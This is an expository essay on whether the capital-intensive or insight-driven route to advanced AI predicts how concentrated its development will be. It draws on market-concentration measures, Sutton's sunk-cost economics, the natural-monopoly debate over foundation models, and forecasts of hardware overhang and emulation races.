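# Whether the Technical Route to Advanced AI Predicts How Concentrated Its Development Will Be

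## The question, and how concentration is measured

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how many organisations will be able to build its most advanced systems. The number matters for policy because, if only one or two developers can build them, a few executives or officials make most of the decisions and a regulator knows which organisations to deal with. With dozens of developers, no single one controls the pace of development, and an agreement that leaves out a few of them may fail.

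People often guess how many developers will reach advanced AI based on the technology it will require. If it comes mainly from spending on computing hardware, they tend to assume that only a few very rich developers will get there. If it comes mainly from ideas that a small team could test, they tend to assume that many will get there, or that one team nobody was watching will get there first.

"Advanced" AI has no agreed threshold. One definition is based on effects. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" for systems that would bring about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Ben Cottier adopts this definition in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*. It is generally agreed that nobody has built such a system, so most of the available evidence concerns frontier models, meaning models at or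 near the highest general capability available at the time.

Inferring the number of developers from the technology is less reliable than it looks. A high price keeps out poorer rivals, but an expensive project is also hard to hide, because suppliers and neighbours notice how much land, power and chips it needs. A rich rival who sees it can work out that they should spend a similar sum on the same thing. Several teams may find a cheap idea within months of each other if it is close to what everyone in the field already knows, but a single team may find a stranger one, keep it quiet and remain the only developer for years. Either route could therefore end with one developer or many, and the question is whether the route shifts the odds enough to be worth knowing.

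Developers on the *capital-intensive route* make progress mainly by spending money on hardware, plants, energy and data, while those on the *insight-driven route* depend mainly on ideas that a small team could find and test. Real projects fall somewhere between the two.

### Training, compute and scaling laws

A large AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connection strengths, or weights, determine what it does. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network and adjust the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected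 examples and reward it for good answers, which takes less computing but a great deal of labour. "Compute" is the amount of calculation used, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, each costing around $500 million in compute alone. Newer "reasoning" systems also use a good deal of compute after training because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

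What makes the spending attractive is that developers can estimate part of the return in advance. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as its size, its data or its compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, gives the general form:

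L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. On logarithmic axes, a plot of the loss above the floor against compute is close to a straight line. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit a line to their results, and extend it to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

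The exponent α is small in many experiments on language models. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving that loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. This has two opposing effects on concentration. Each further step down the curve requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one, so fewer and fewer developers can afford it. Yet a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget ends up only slightly behind in loss. The curve is not much help in judging whether that rival is also only slightly behind in anything a user or a military would care about. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that particular skills can appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people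 prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

The same formula also shows how the two routes mix. A and α describe one way of building and training a model. If someone finds a method that needs only a fifth of the compute for the same result, every developer who knows it benefits as if it had five times the hardware. A better method therefore shifts the curve that developers otherwise move along by buying more compute. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the growth of training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Multiplied together, these give a 10- to 30-fold gain in effective compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply between three tenths and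 a little over half of that gain.

That fraction is not the share of the insight-driven route, because the definition requires that a small team could both find the idea and test it, and many improvements to large models show their worth only in large experiments. The report adds that research and development takes up most of AI companies' compute spending. A change to the training method that took ten thousand chips to confirm belongs nearer the capital-intensive end, even though it is an idea.

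### Four meanings of concentration

"Concentration" is how far an activity lies in the hands of few actors, and people who use the word about AI may have any of four things in mind:

- the number of independent developers, meaning actors that reach a capability without copying the first one's designs, weights or outputs;
- the lag, meaning the time between the first developer's reaching a capability and the next one's matching it;
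- the share of users or of usage that each developer holds;
- control of supplies such as chips, cloud computing and electricity.

These kinds of concentration don't always occur together. Ten developers might have equally good models while nine users in ten stay with the most familiar brand. Or ten developers might have equal shares of users but all depend on one factory for their chips. A forecast that "AI will be concentrated" could be true in one of these senses and false in the other three, which is one reason arguments about it don't get resolved.

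For three of the four, economists have a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squares of each actor's percentage share. Four equal firms score 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores the maximum of 10,000 (100²). Squaring gives large shares extra weight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which scores 2,600. If one of the four firms held 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, the score would be 5,200. American agencies generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

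Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. An index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal actors. The market with the 70 percent firm comes to 1.9, so although it has four firms, it is about as concentrated as a market with two equal firms. The 1,800 threshold corresponds to between five and six equal actors.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) put the layers of the AI industry on this one scale, with values as of July 2026. The values show how much the answer depends on what one counts. The last column below is calculated by division.

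| What is counted | HHI | Equal-sized actors |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations producing frontier models (2025) | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage of frontier models, by provider | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models, by developer's country (2026, part-year) | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
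| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, by company | about 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print the finest circuits. The number of producers within this one industry therefore ranges from about twenty to one, depending on the product. The same set of models looks fragmented when counted by organisation but highly concentrated when counted by country, because American and Chinese organisations produce almost all of them.

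The developer index is based on the number of models each organisation released, so a developer with several middling models counts for more than one with a single excellent model. The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Akimitsu offers it as a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform. Where a source lumps small participants together, Akimitsu leaves their squared shares out of the sum, which makes the values lower bounds. Economists have also long disagreed about what concentration figures show. Carl Shapiro and others, whom Akimitsu cites, warn against inferring market power directly from concentration, since a market can become more concentrated because an efficient firm wins customers. Changing the market's boundary can even reverse the trend. In the United States, product markets became more concentrated nationally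 between 1990 and 2014 but less concentrated locally.

The index also doesn't measure the lag between developers. An industry of four developers with equal shares scores 2,500 whether all four reach each new capability within a month of each other or the leader is three years ahead and the rest keep their customers by selling older models cheaply. That difference is almost all that matters to anyone worried that a single developer might gain a decisive advantage, so they have to measure the lag directly, in months.

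Control of supplies raises a different difficulty, because the same companies appear at several points in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations and the links between them. It defines an organisation as "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. A cloud company may rent computing to model developers while training models of its own, and investors also link some of these firms. A developer that is technically independent, in that it has copied nobody, can therefore still need a competitor to keep supplying it. The map is densest around the 36 model providers where the search began, and it omits private deals, so it is better for finding such ties than for ruling them out.

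### Independent discovery and fast following

Counting developers also requires distinguishing independent developers from fast followers. An independent developer reaches a capability without copying anything from the first developer. A fast follower arrives soon after the first by using published, leaked or purchased knowledge of what it did. Both add to the number of organisations with the capability, but independent discoveries suggest that it was within reach of several teams anyway, while fast followers show only that it is easy to copy once it exists. A leader can slow fast followers by publishing less and guarding its models, but this does not slow teams that would have found the answer on their own.

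Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied nine models resembling GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. These models spread through open publication, replication and incremental research. Access to compute was a significant barrier for the teams building them, while open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3's abilities sped up their work. The nine models are good evidence that others could follow OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about how many teams would have built such a model in those years with nobody to follow.

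Distillation, a cheaper way to follow the leading developers, has since become common. Developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, though it can spread capabilities even from models whose weights are secret. A simple count of developers would therefore make an industry with one leader and ten distillers look unconcentrated.

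A team that has learned only that a method works, without seeing its design or outputs, is an awkward intermediate case. The team and its backers no longer have to wonder whether the effort is hopeless. If the team succeeds, it has on a strict reading discovered the method independently, but its success is little evidence of whether it would have tried without the news.

### Where the question was posed, and what could answer it

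An early statement of the question for AI came from a workshop on 26 January 2015. *Event: Multipolar AI workshop with Robin Hanson* (Katja Grace, 2015) announced it on behalf of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, and Hanson, who studies the social consequences of running human minds as software. "Multipolar" meant a future in which society still has many similarly influential agents, rather than a single winner who takes all.

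AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects* collects participants' suggestions without ranking them. The first item is a set of questions based on the assumption that AI software will resemble other software: how concentrated software development typically is, how far ahead the leading team is, how often the lead changes, and how likely a large company with existing infrastructure is to take the lead in a field it has only just entered. Other items concern what might tip the world between multipolar and "unipolar" outcomes, and how far significantly new ideas will drive progress towards general AI. The participants also wanted a record of the past "lumpiness" of AI success, meaning the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. They reasoned that lumpy progress gives a single project more chance of a substantial advantage. A further item is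 whether lumpy origins lead to lumpy economic outcomes, that is, whether a team that succeeded years before the others would gain extreme influence and keep it.

The list contains questions and hardly any findings, and the evidence that might answer them is scattered over several disciplines. Economic theory connects the cost of entering an industry with the number of firms that can survive in it, but mostly for products that firms already know how to make. Forecasters have argued over whether hardware or ideas will be the last requirement to be met, and their arguments are useful mainly for exposing hidden assumptions. Lists of discoveries that several people made independently, of which the sociologist Robert Merton's are the best known, could show how often an idea occurs to more than one team, although they omit discoveries that were kept secret. Patents and publications cover far more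 inventions and can be counted properly, but they record only who filed or published, not everyone who was able to.

Case histories of nuclear weapons, leading-edge chips and gene editing show how cost, secrecy and the number of successful teams changed over the full course of each technology. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, though they can disprove one. The record of AI itself is the most direct evidence, since it includes actual developers, prices and lags up to late 2026. But nearly all of the recent record comes from years when spending on compute was rising steeply, and it has few examples of a small team's idea making big budgets unnecessary.

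## What economic theory predicts from the cost of entry

The cost of entering a market limits the number of firms because each entrant has to earn it back from customers it shares with the others. *Changing Industry Structure* (Duvall and Ford, 2001), a study of American telephone and broadcasting markets, works through the standard two-stage version of this argument. Firms first decide whether to enter at a sunk cost F, which they cannot recover by leaving. The firms that entered then compete.

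Suppose buyers spend a fixed total of S on the product, so that doubling the price halves the quantity they buy. N identical firms sell it, and each unit costs c to make. Each firm chooses its output on the assumption that the others will not change theirs, which economists call Cournot competition. The number of firms follows in four steps:

1. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price of that unit but pushes down the price of everything else it sells. When no firm can gain by changing its output, the price p is c · N/(N − 1). Two firms charge twice the unit cost, and ten charge 11 percent above it.
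2. The profit on each unit, p − c, then equals p/N, so a firm keeps 1/N of its revenue.
3. Each firm's revenue is S/N, so its profit before the entry cost is S/N².
4. Firms keep entering as long as S/N² is at least F. The market has room for √(S/F) firms, rounded down.

If S is $100 billion, the results are as follows.

| Entry cost | Firms | Each firm's profit before entry cost | The same with one more firm | HHI |
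|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | 1,000 |
| $10 billion | 3 | $11.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 3,333 |
| $25 billion | 2 | $25 billion | $11.1 billion | 5,000 |

Because of the square root, the entry cost has to quadruple to halve the number of firms. Only its ratio to S matters. If both grow tenfold, N stays the same, so predicting the number of firms requires an estimate of the market as well as the entry cost. The two figures must also cover the same period. A developer whose model is out of date in a year must recover its training cost from about a year's sales. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, states the same condition for AI suppliers, who train a model if their margin on each unit of usage, multiplied by the usage they expect over the model's life, covers the training cost.

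The number of firms also depends on how hard they compete on price. Duvall and Ford add a factor φ, so that N = √(φS/F). Cournot competition has φ = 1, and lower values mean tougher competition. At φ = 0.25, the ten firms in the table become five. At φ = 0, known as Bertrand competition, firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the unit cost, and none recovers F. Firms that foresee this stay out once one rival is in, and that rival charges a monopoly price. Fierce price competition can therefore leave a market with few firms, although regulators tend to read this as a sign of weak competition.

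Price competition gives the Cournot result, however, when firms must build capacity before they sell and cannot exceed it. This may fit AI companies while they are short of chips to run their models, but it would stop fitting if they had idle chips.

### When firms choose how much to spend

So far, F has been a cost that the technology determines, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. John Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), separated such "exogenous" sunk costs from "endogenous" ones, which firms choose to raise because the spending makes buyers willing to pay more. His main examples are advertising and research. When a market grows, a given improvement in quality earns more, so every firm has a reason to spend more on quality. The extra revenue funds that spending instead of supporting more firms.

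Suppose competition pushes each firm's spending to a tenth of the market's size, so that F = 0.1S. Then N = √(S/(0.1S)) = √10, or about 3.2. A $10 billion market then supports three firms spending $1 billion each, and a $10 trillion market supports three firms spending $1 trillion each.

The tenth is not arbitrary. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the cost function that Sutton used:

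F(u) = κ + (a/γ)(u^γ − 1)

Here u is the product's quality, with 1 as the minimum, κ is the unavoidable cost of entry and a is the unit cost of research. The exponent γ, which is greater than 1, governs how quickly the returns to research diminish. If γ is 3, doubling an already high quality costs about eight times as much. Firms enter, choose u, and then compete in quantities. If the market grows without limit, the number of firms approaches the solution of

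N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

For γ = 3, this gives 3.2 firms, each spending about a tenth of the market. For γ = 2 it gives 2.6, and for γ = 10 about 6.9. Neither S nor κ appears in the equation, so in a very large market the initial cost of entry makes no difference. If κ is below a/γ, the number of firms rises at first and then falls once the research race begins. This casts doubt on the assumption that the insight-driven route leads to many developers. A field that small teams could enter cheaply may still end up with three firms if money can later buy quality that customers will pay for.

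Diminishing returns to compute could work in the other direction. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, as in the earlier example, and we make the crude assumption that buyers value a model in inverse proportion to its loss above the floor, then γ is 20 and there is room for nearly twelve firms, however large the market. If a slightly lower loss lets a model finish a job it would otherwise fail, buyers will pay much more for that model, γ will be smaller, and fewer firms will survive.

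### Why research spending does not settle it

Sutton derived a lower bound on concentration, a level below which an industry should not stay. He did not try to predict the exact level because it depends too much on details that outsiders cannot observe. When products differ, for instance, a market of a given size might have a separate firm in every niche or the same few firms in all of them.

*Technology and Market Structure* (1998) ties the bound to an "escalation parameter", alpha, which measures how much a firm gains by outspending its rivals on research. Suppose one firm in an industry of many small firms with small research budgets considers spending $1 billion. If that would bring it a profit of 5 percent of the industry's sales no matter how many small rivals there are, the firm more than recovers its spending once sales pass $20 billion. In such a high-alpha industry, a growing market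 can't stay fragmented. In a low-alpha industry, enough small rivals can reduce the big spender's profit until the plan is not worth trying. Vahaly's review of the book gives Sutton's comparison of such a plan to a lottery ticket whose expected prize is too small to justify buying it.

Alpha is high when research raises what buyers will pay and an advance in one line of research also takes customers from the others. Colour film is Sutton's example. Pharmaceutical companies spend heavily on research, yet Sutton classes theirs as a low-alpha industry, according to another review of the book, Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000). The second condition would explain this, since a better heart drug does not attract patients who need an antibiotic. An industry that spends heavily on research can therefore have many firms or few, and Sheldon gives this as the reason economists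 comparing industries have found only a weak link between research intensity and concentration.

Nobody can measure alpha directly, as the reviewers in Times Higher Education complain. Sutton instead uses the share of an industry's sales that comes from its largest class of product. Among research-heavy industries, concentration should rise with that share. In industries that do little research, market growth should bring in more firms whatever the share is. For AI, the prediction depends on how broadly one defines the product. If a single general model is the best choice for programming, translation and medical questions, the largest class is nearly the whole market and alpha is probably high. If each use benefits from a separate line of research, AI could look more like pharmaceuticals.

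### Tests and an extension

The main predictions have held up fairly well. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared markets with exogenous and endogenous sunk costs and found support for most of them. Minimum concentration was lower in the markets with exogenous sunk costs, and it fell faster as those markets grew. In relatively large markets, escalating spending on advertising or research blocked entry. Symeonidis found that concentration in British manufacturing fell with market size in exogenous-cost industries, but that this relationship did not hold where firms spent heavily on advertising or research. Tougher price competition was associated with higher concentration in both groups, as the φ in the formula implies. Marín and Siotis, in *Innovation and Market Structure*, defined markets within the chemical industry as narrowly as they could, using industry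 sources to identify which products buyers treat as substitutes. They reported strong support for both of Sutton's books.

But these tests were on established industries, where firms had had decades to enter, merge and fail. They are better evidence about how concentrated an industry eventually becomes than about how concentrated it is in its first ten years.

Sheldon's own case, genetically modified crops, covers the earlier period, though the paper calls its evidence for the fit to theory "casual empiricism". In the 1980s, the field consisted of many small start-ups doing basic research. In the 1990s, tailoring a crop came to require three kinds of intellectual property: methods for transforming plants, the genes themselves, and elite seed stock. The start-ups' ideas were as important as before, but a firm now needed several of them together. That raised the sunk cost, and large life-science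 companies bought up the start-ups. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of American field trials of these crops after 1998.

Licensing could reduce this concentration. *Endogenous R&D Investment and Market Structure* (Anderson and Sheldon, 2011), a preliminary theoretical paper, adds licensing to Sutton's model. Rivals can then pay to use a leader's technology instead of repeating the research. Concentration is lower than in Sutton's version, but it still does not fall towards zero as the market grows. In the paper's two-firm example, the leader offers a licence only if its own research is cheap and the two products are fairly different. It never offers one when the products are identical, because the licensee would take its customers. AI developers who sell close substitutes would therefore have little reason to license their best methods to one another.

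### The natural-monopoly argument for AI

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied similar reasoning to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They predicted that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, while answering one more question cost very little. The same model could serve many industries after minor changes. Early entrants had also secured chips, data and engineers that were in short supply. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among less capable models, which need fewer of these resources.

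A natural monopoly in this sense can still have several firms. In the √(S/F) model, a single firm could always supply the market more cheaply, because each rival repeats the same entry spending. Yet a $100 billion market with a $1 billion entry cost supports ten firms, and $9 billion of their combined entry spending is duplicated. Under Cournot competition, only one firm remains when the entry cost F exceeds a quarter of the market size S. Below that threshold, predicting a single firm requires assuming either price competition close to Bertrand's or a race in quality that one developer wins outright.

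Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, revised their account of the market fourteen months later. By then, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models, which they described as close to Bertrand competition. The count is weaker evidence against the 2023 prediction than it looks, because the original GPT-4 was no longer at the frontier, and they had expected competition behind the frontier. The close ranking of the leading models was more surprising. In head-to-head comparisons, users would have preferred the top model to the runner-up only about 55 percent of the time.

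Korinek and Vipra still held that rising investment reduces the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but added that the market is growing too and that it is unclear whether investment or the market will grow faster. Developers' spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling each year. Under the formula, if F triples each year while S only doubles, N is multiplied by √(2/3) each year, a fall of 18 percent, and ten firms become three in five years. If S quadruples each year instead, N grows by 15 percent a year.

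In theory, firms that foresaw near-Bertrand prices should have stayed out of the market, yet many developers now compete at those prices. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to each firm's hope of surviving a later shake-out. Many digital platforms went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few with monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising costs had already led to three deals in 2024, in which larger companies in effect took over the developers Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai. They also describe a feedback loop that the simple model leaves out, in which a developer with better models can use them to build the next generation faster. Its lead may then widen unless further progress becomes harder at a similar rate.

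### Why several developers might survive

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the prediction itself in *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*. They respond to economists and antitrust scholars who compare AI companies to railways, because both have high fixed costs, and to social networks, because more users bring more training data, which improves the models. Korinek and Vipra also largely reject the comparison to social networks, because one person gains little when another joins ChatGPT. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that learning from user data can even favour firms that are behind, if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

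The railway comparison is most convincing if the models are interchangeable. In *Markets for Models* (2025), a theoretical study, a buyer can purchase several firms' models and decide how much weight to give each. A newcomer can then sell a model that is no better than the leader's, provided it adds enough to the combination to be worth its price, which is easier if it makes different mistakes. The 55 percent figure doesn't show whether real models differ in this way, since users would split almost evenly whether two models were nearly identical or very different but suited to different people. *Up the Stack*, an essay on the AI business, takes the less hopeful view that models are largely undifferentiated and switching costs are low, though it describes the industry as still in transition.

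Investors can also keep more firms in the market than its revenue justifies. If backers are prepared to write off half of a $10 billion entry cost, each firm has to recover only $5 billion, and the $100 billion market holds four firms instead of three. Some backers have their own reasons to accept losses. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models did not undercut its main business. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, had a model among the top three within 17 months, and Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the frontier was to anyone willing to spend enough. Such losses may not last, but if the development that matters happens within a few years, firms that fail afterwards will still have been developing AI during that period.

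Knowledge that leaks from the leaders lowers the entry cost for those who follow. If a follower could enter for $2 billion because others had already tried the methods that fail, the same market would support seven such firms, compared with three at $10 billion. Many of the seven would be fast followers, however, and some firm would still have to spend the full $10 billion first. Developers have also made copying harder. Korinek and Vipra note that most AI companies published their model designs fairly freely before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and have since become more secretive. A newcomer can still hire the leaders' staff, but has to pay them a premium to move.

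Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let a company offer AI services without paying for pre-training, much as a licence does in Anderson and Sheldon's model. But a free substitute also takes revenue from developers who charge, which lowers S for the next expensive model. Open weights could therefore increase the number of firms selling AI services and reduce the number that can afford to train frontier models.

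Requiring developers to be more open may not help either. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that sets both its licence fee and its degree of openness, knowing that openness makes a future rival's model easier to adopt. Under some conditions, the developer charges little at first so that customers gain experience with its model and stay. A rule requiring full openness can make it impossible to keep them, so the developer raises its fee while it still has them, and customers may invest less in adapting the model than they would without the rule.

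The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) counts eight developers offering the best available performance for the price, up from two developers three years earlier, but still calls the market highly oligopolistic because entry is so expensive. Eight is well above the one or few that Vipra and Korinek predicted. It would be unsurprising under √(S/F) in a fast-growing market, though, and it cannot show whether a shake-out is coming.

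### Races, shortages and states

The formula assumes that any firm can enter by paying F, but in AI, money may not be enough. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* describes how Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and its manufacturer TSMC ration supply among customers instead of raising prices until demand falls. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for manufacturing and memory that a newcomer could not match within a reasonable time. On the insight-driven route, a newcomer needs the idea itself, and a low F does not indicate how many teams will think of it.

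Economists use a different kind of model to study who finishes first. In Loury (1979), each firm's research spending gives it a random completion date, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. If five identical firms each take two years on average, and their completion times are independent, the first finishes after about five months on average, and the second about six months later if the others carry on. This lag can't be worked out from S and F alone. A market that can support only one firm in the long run might have five capable developers within a few years, while a market with room for ten might go a long time without a second.

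Governments may not need revenue from sales to justify entry, because a state that wants advanced AI for its security can pay F out of taxes. The number of such states depends on their budgets, their access to chips and engineers, and how much they fear being without the technology. Each new firm lowers the profit that the next one can expect, but a rival state's programme may be a government's strongest reason to start its own.

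## Forecasters' arguments about which ingredient arrives last

Unlike economists who study market entry, forecasters of advanced AI have to guess which ingredients are still missing. Some argue that the last ingredient to arrive shapes the competition. If only cheaper hardware is missing, everyone can track how close it is, but a missing idea may surprise everyone except the team that has it.

Robin Hanson applied this reasoning to whole brain emulation, meaning software that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. His *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012) lists three requirements: a lot of fast computing, a way to scan brains at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Engineers would combine the scan with the cell models and run the result.

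If computing is the last of the three to arrive, Hanson expects a gradual and foreseeable transition. The price of computing falls fairly steadily, so investors can estimate years ahead when an emulation will cost less than a human worker. If the cell models come last, cheap computers and finished scans will already exist, and a burst of insight could produce working emulations with little notice. The team that had the insight might then be well ahead. Hanson had already linked the modelling of small brain units to a sharp transition in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the related point that the order of the technologies affects how much warning people get.

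Scanning fits the pattern less well. Microscopes can already resolve enough detail but are far too slow to image a whole human brain, so the remaining work may mostly be buying many expensive machines. Yet one good scan is enough for any number of copies. If scanning came last, the final step would require a lot of capital but still produce a sudden result, and rivals who could not afford the machines would have to buy a scan, steal one or wait.

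Emulation is now an unlikely first route to advanced AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent memo on whether to fund emulation work, finds it valuable mainly if a global moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature, and considers that unlikely. Emulation is still a useful example because its ingredients are easy to tell apart. In machine learning, a better training method can substitute for more hardware, which makes the ingredients harder to separate, so there may be no "last" one.

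### The hardware overhang

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, extended the reasoning to AI in general. They began with a popular forecast that computing power exceeding the human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, that suitable software would follow within about two more, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. The weak point is the second step, because good hardware does not tell anyone how to write the software. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises what follows:

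1. More hardware makes a working AI more effective, because its owner can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
2. If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford to run it. It takes up nearly all the computing they can pay for.
3. They have little left over for extra copies, so further progress is tied at first to the growth of hardware.
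4. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the missing ideas.
5. When they find them, the available machines can run many copies at once. This surplus is the *hardware overhang*.

If the software for advanced AI is ready when the hardware first becomes affordable, a given budget pays for one copy of the AI. If the software takes another 20 years and the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget pays for 2^10 copies, or about a thousand. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that advanced AI would probably arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late, and that it is hard to argue consistently for an arrival that is both late and gradual.

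In 2010, the evidence seemed to suggest that software was the limiting factor. Sandberg noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected a serial bottleneck, in which 10,000 people working for one year cannot replace 1,000 people working for ten. Evidence since 2020 counts against the strong version of this view. Developers have made large and partly predictable improvements by using more compute, and the leading ones have spent on a scale that resembles the hardware-limited case. Some further idea may still be missing, and Steven Byrnes still expects a small team to find it.

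Another premise, that creating an AI takes roughly as much hardware as running it, has held up less well, because training a neural network takes far more computation than using it. By the usual approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, and producing a token takes about two. A developer that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore use the same amount of computation to generate 45 trillion. If training took 90 days, the same hardware could then run more than half a million copies for 90 days, each writing ten tokens a second. Real systems generate text less efficiently than they train on it, which could make the number of copies several times smaller. Even so, a developer that had spent all it could afford on training would have a large overhang on the day it finished.

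AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) gives a reason not to read too much into this. Almost every software product is expensive to create and cheap to copy, but a new audio player, for example, usually replaces one that was only slightly worse and already on every machine. Half a million copies of a new model would likewise matter less if half a million copies of last year's model were already at work, and more if the new model were the first that could do AI research unaided. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that, soon after AI research is automated, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

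### From speed to the number of developers

Shulman and Sandberg's argument is about speed. Sandberg adds that a sudden breakthrough would create strong first-mover advantages and tempt developers to compromise on safety. These claims don't establish how many developers there would be without further premises.

In the hardware-limited case, concentration depends on how evenly money is spread among developers. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a rival with 1/b of the leader's budget can afford it ln(b)/ln(r) years later. With costs halving every two years, a rival with half the budget is two years behind, and one with a tenth of it is nearly seven years behind. If costs fall threefold a year, which is within the range of recent estimates for better algorithms alone, these lags shrink to about eight months and two years, provided that the rival learns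 of the better methods. Even if advanced AI arrives gradually and is widely foreseen, one developer can therefore be alone at the front for years when nobody else is willing to spend nearly as much.

In the software-limited case, the outcome depends on how soon a second team finds the same idea, how quickly the first team's secret gets out, and who controls the spare hardware. Other people own this hardware overhang, so a team of ten with the crucial idea would have to rent machines, find a rich partner or persuade a government to help. Each of these steps would involve revealing to outsiders that the team has something worth stealing.

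Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) supplies these premises for emulation and concludes that there would be many developers. He doubted that anyone able to direct a trillion dollars would believe in a project with a 1 percent chance of success, because so many clever-looking people make wild claims. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try. Most would fail within a decade, but the others would learn from them. The first success would draw enormous investment to its competitors. Hanson could not imagine many different approaches to emulation, so he expected competitors to need little retooling to copy the leader. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

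Carl Shulman's reply concerned what the leader could do with that year. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can copy its best staff, and the supply of experts no longer holds it back. Shulman described the result with three quantities: the stock of knowledge s, in researcher-years spent on improving emulations; the hardware h; and the efficiency e, which is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

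ds/dt = h · e(s)

The outcome depends on how e responds to s. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval ten times shorter, so a doubling time of one year becomes about five weeks. A developer with a one-year lead is then ten doublings ahead and has about a thousand times as much knowledge as its rival, instead of twice as much. If good ideas become harder to find and e grows only as the square root of s, knowledge that starts near zero grows with the square of the time elapsed. Ten years after the leader starts, a rival that started a year later with the same hardware has 81 percent of the leader's knowledge, and that percentage keeps rising.

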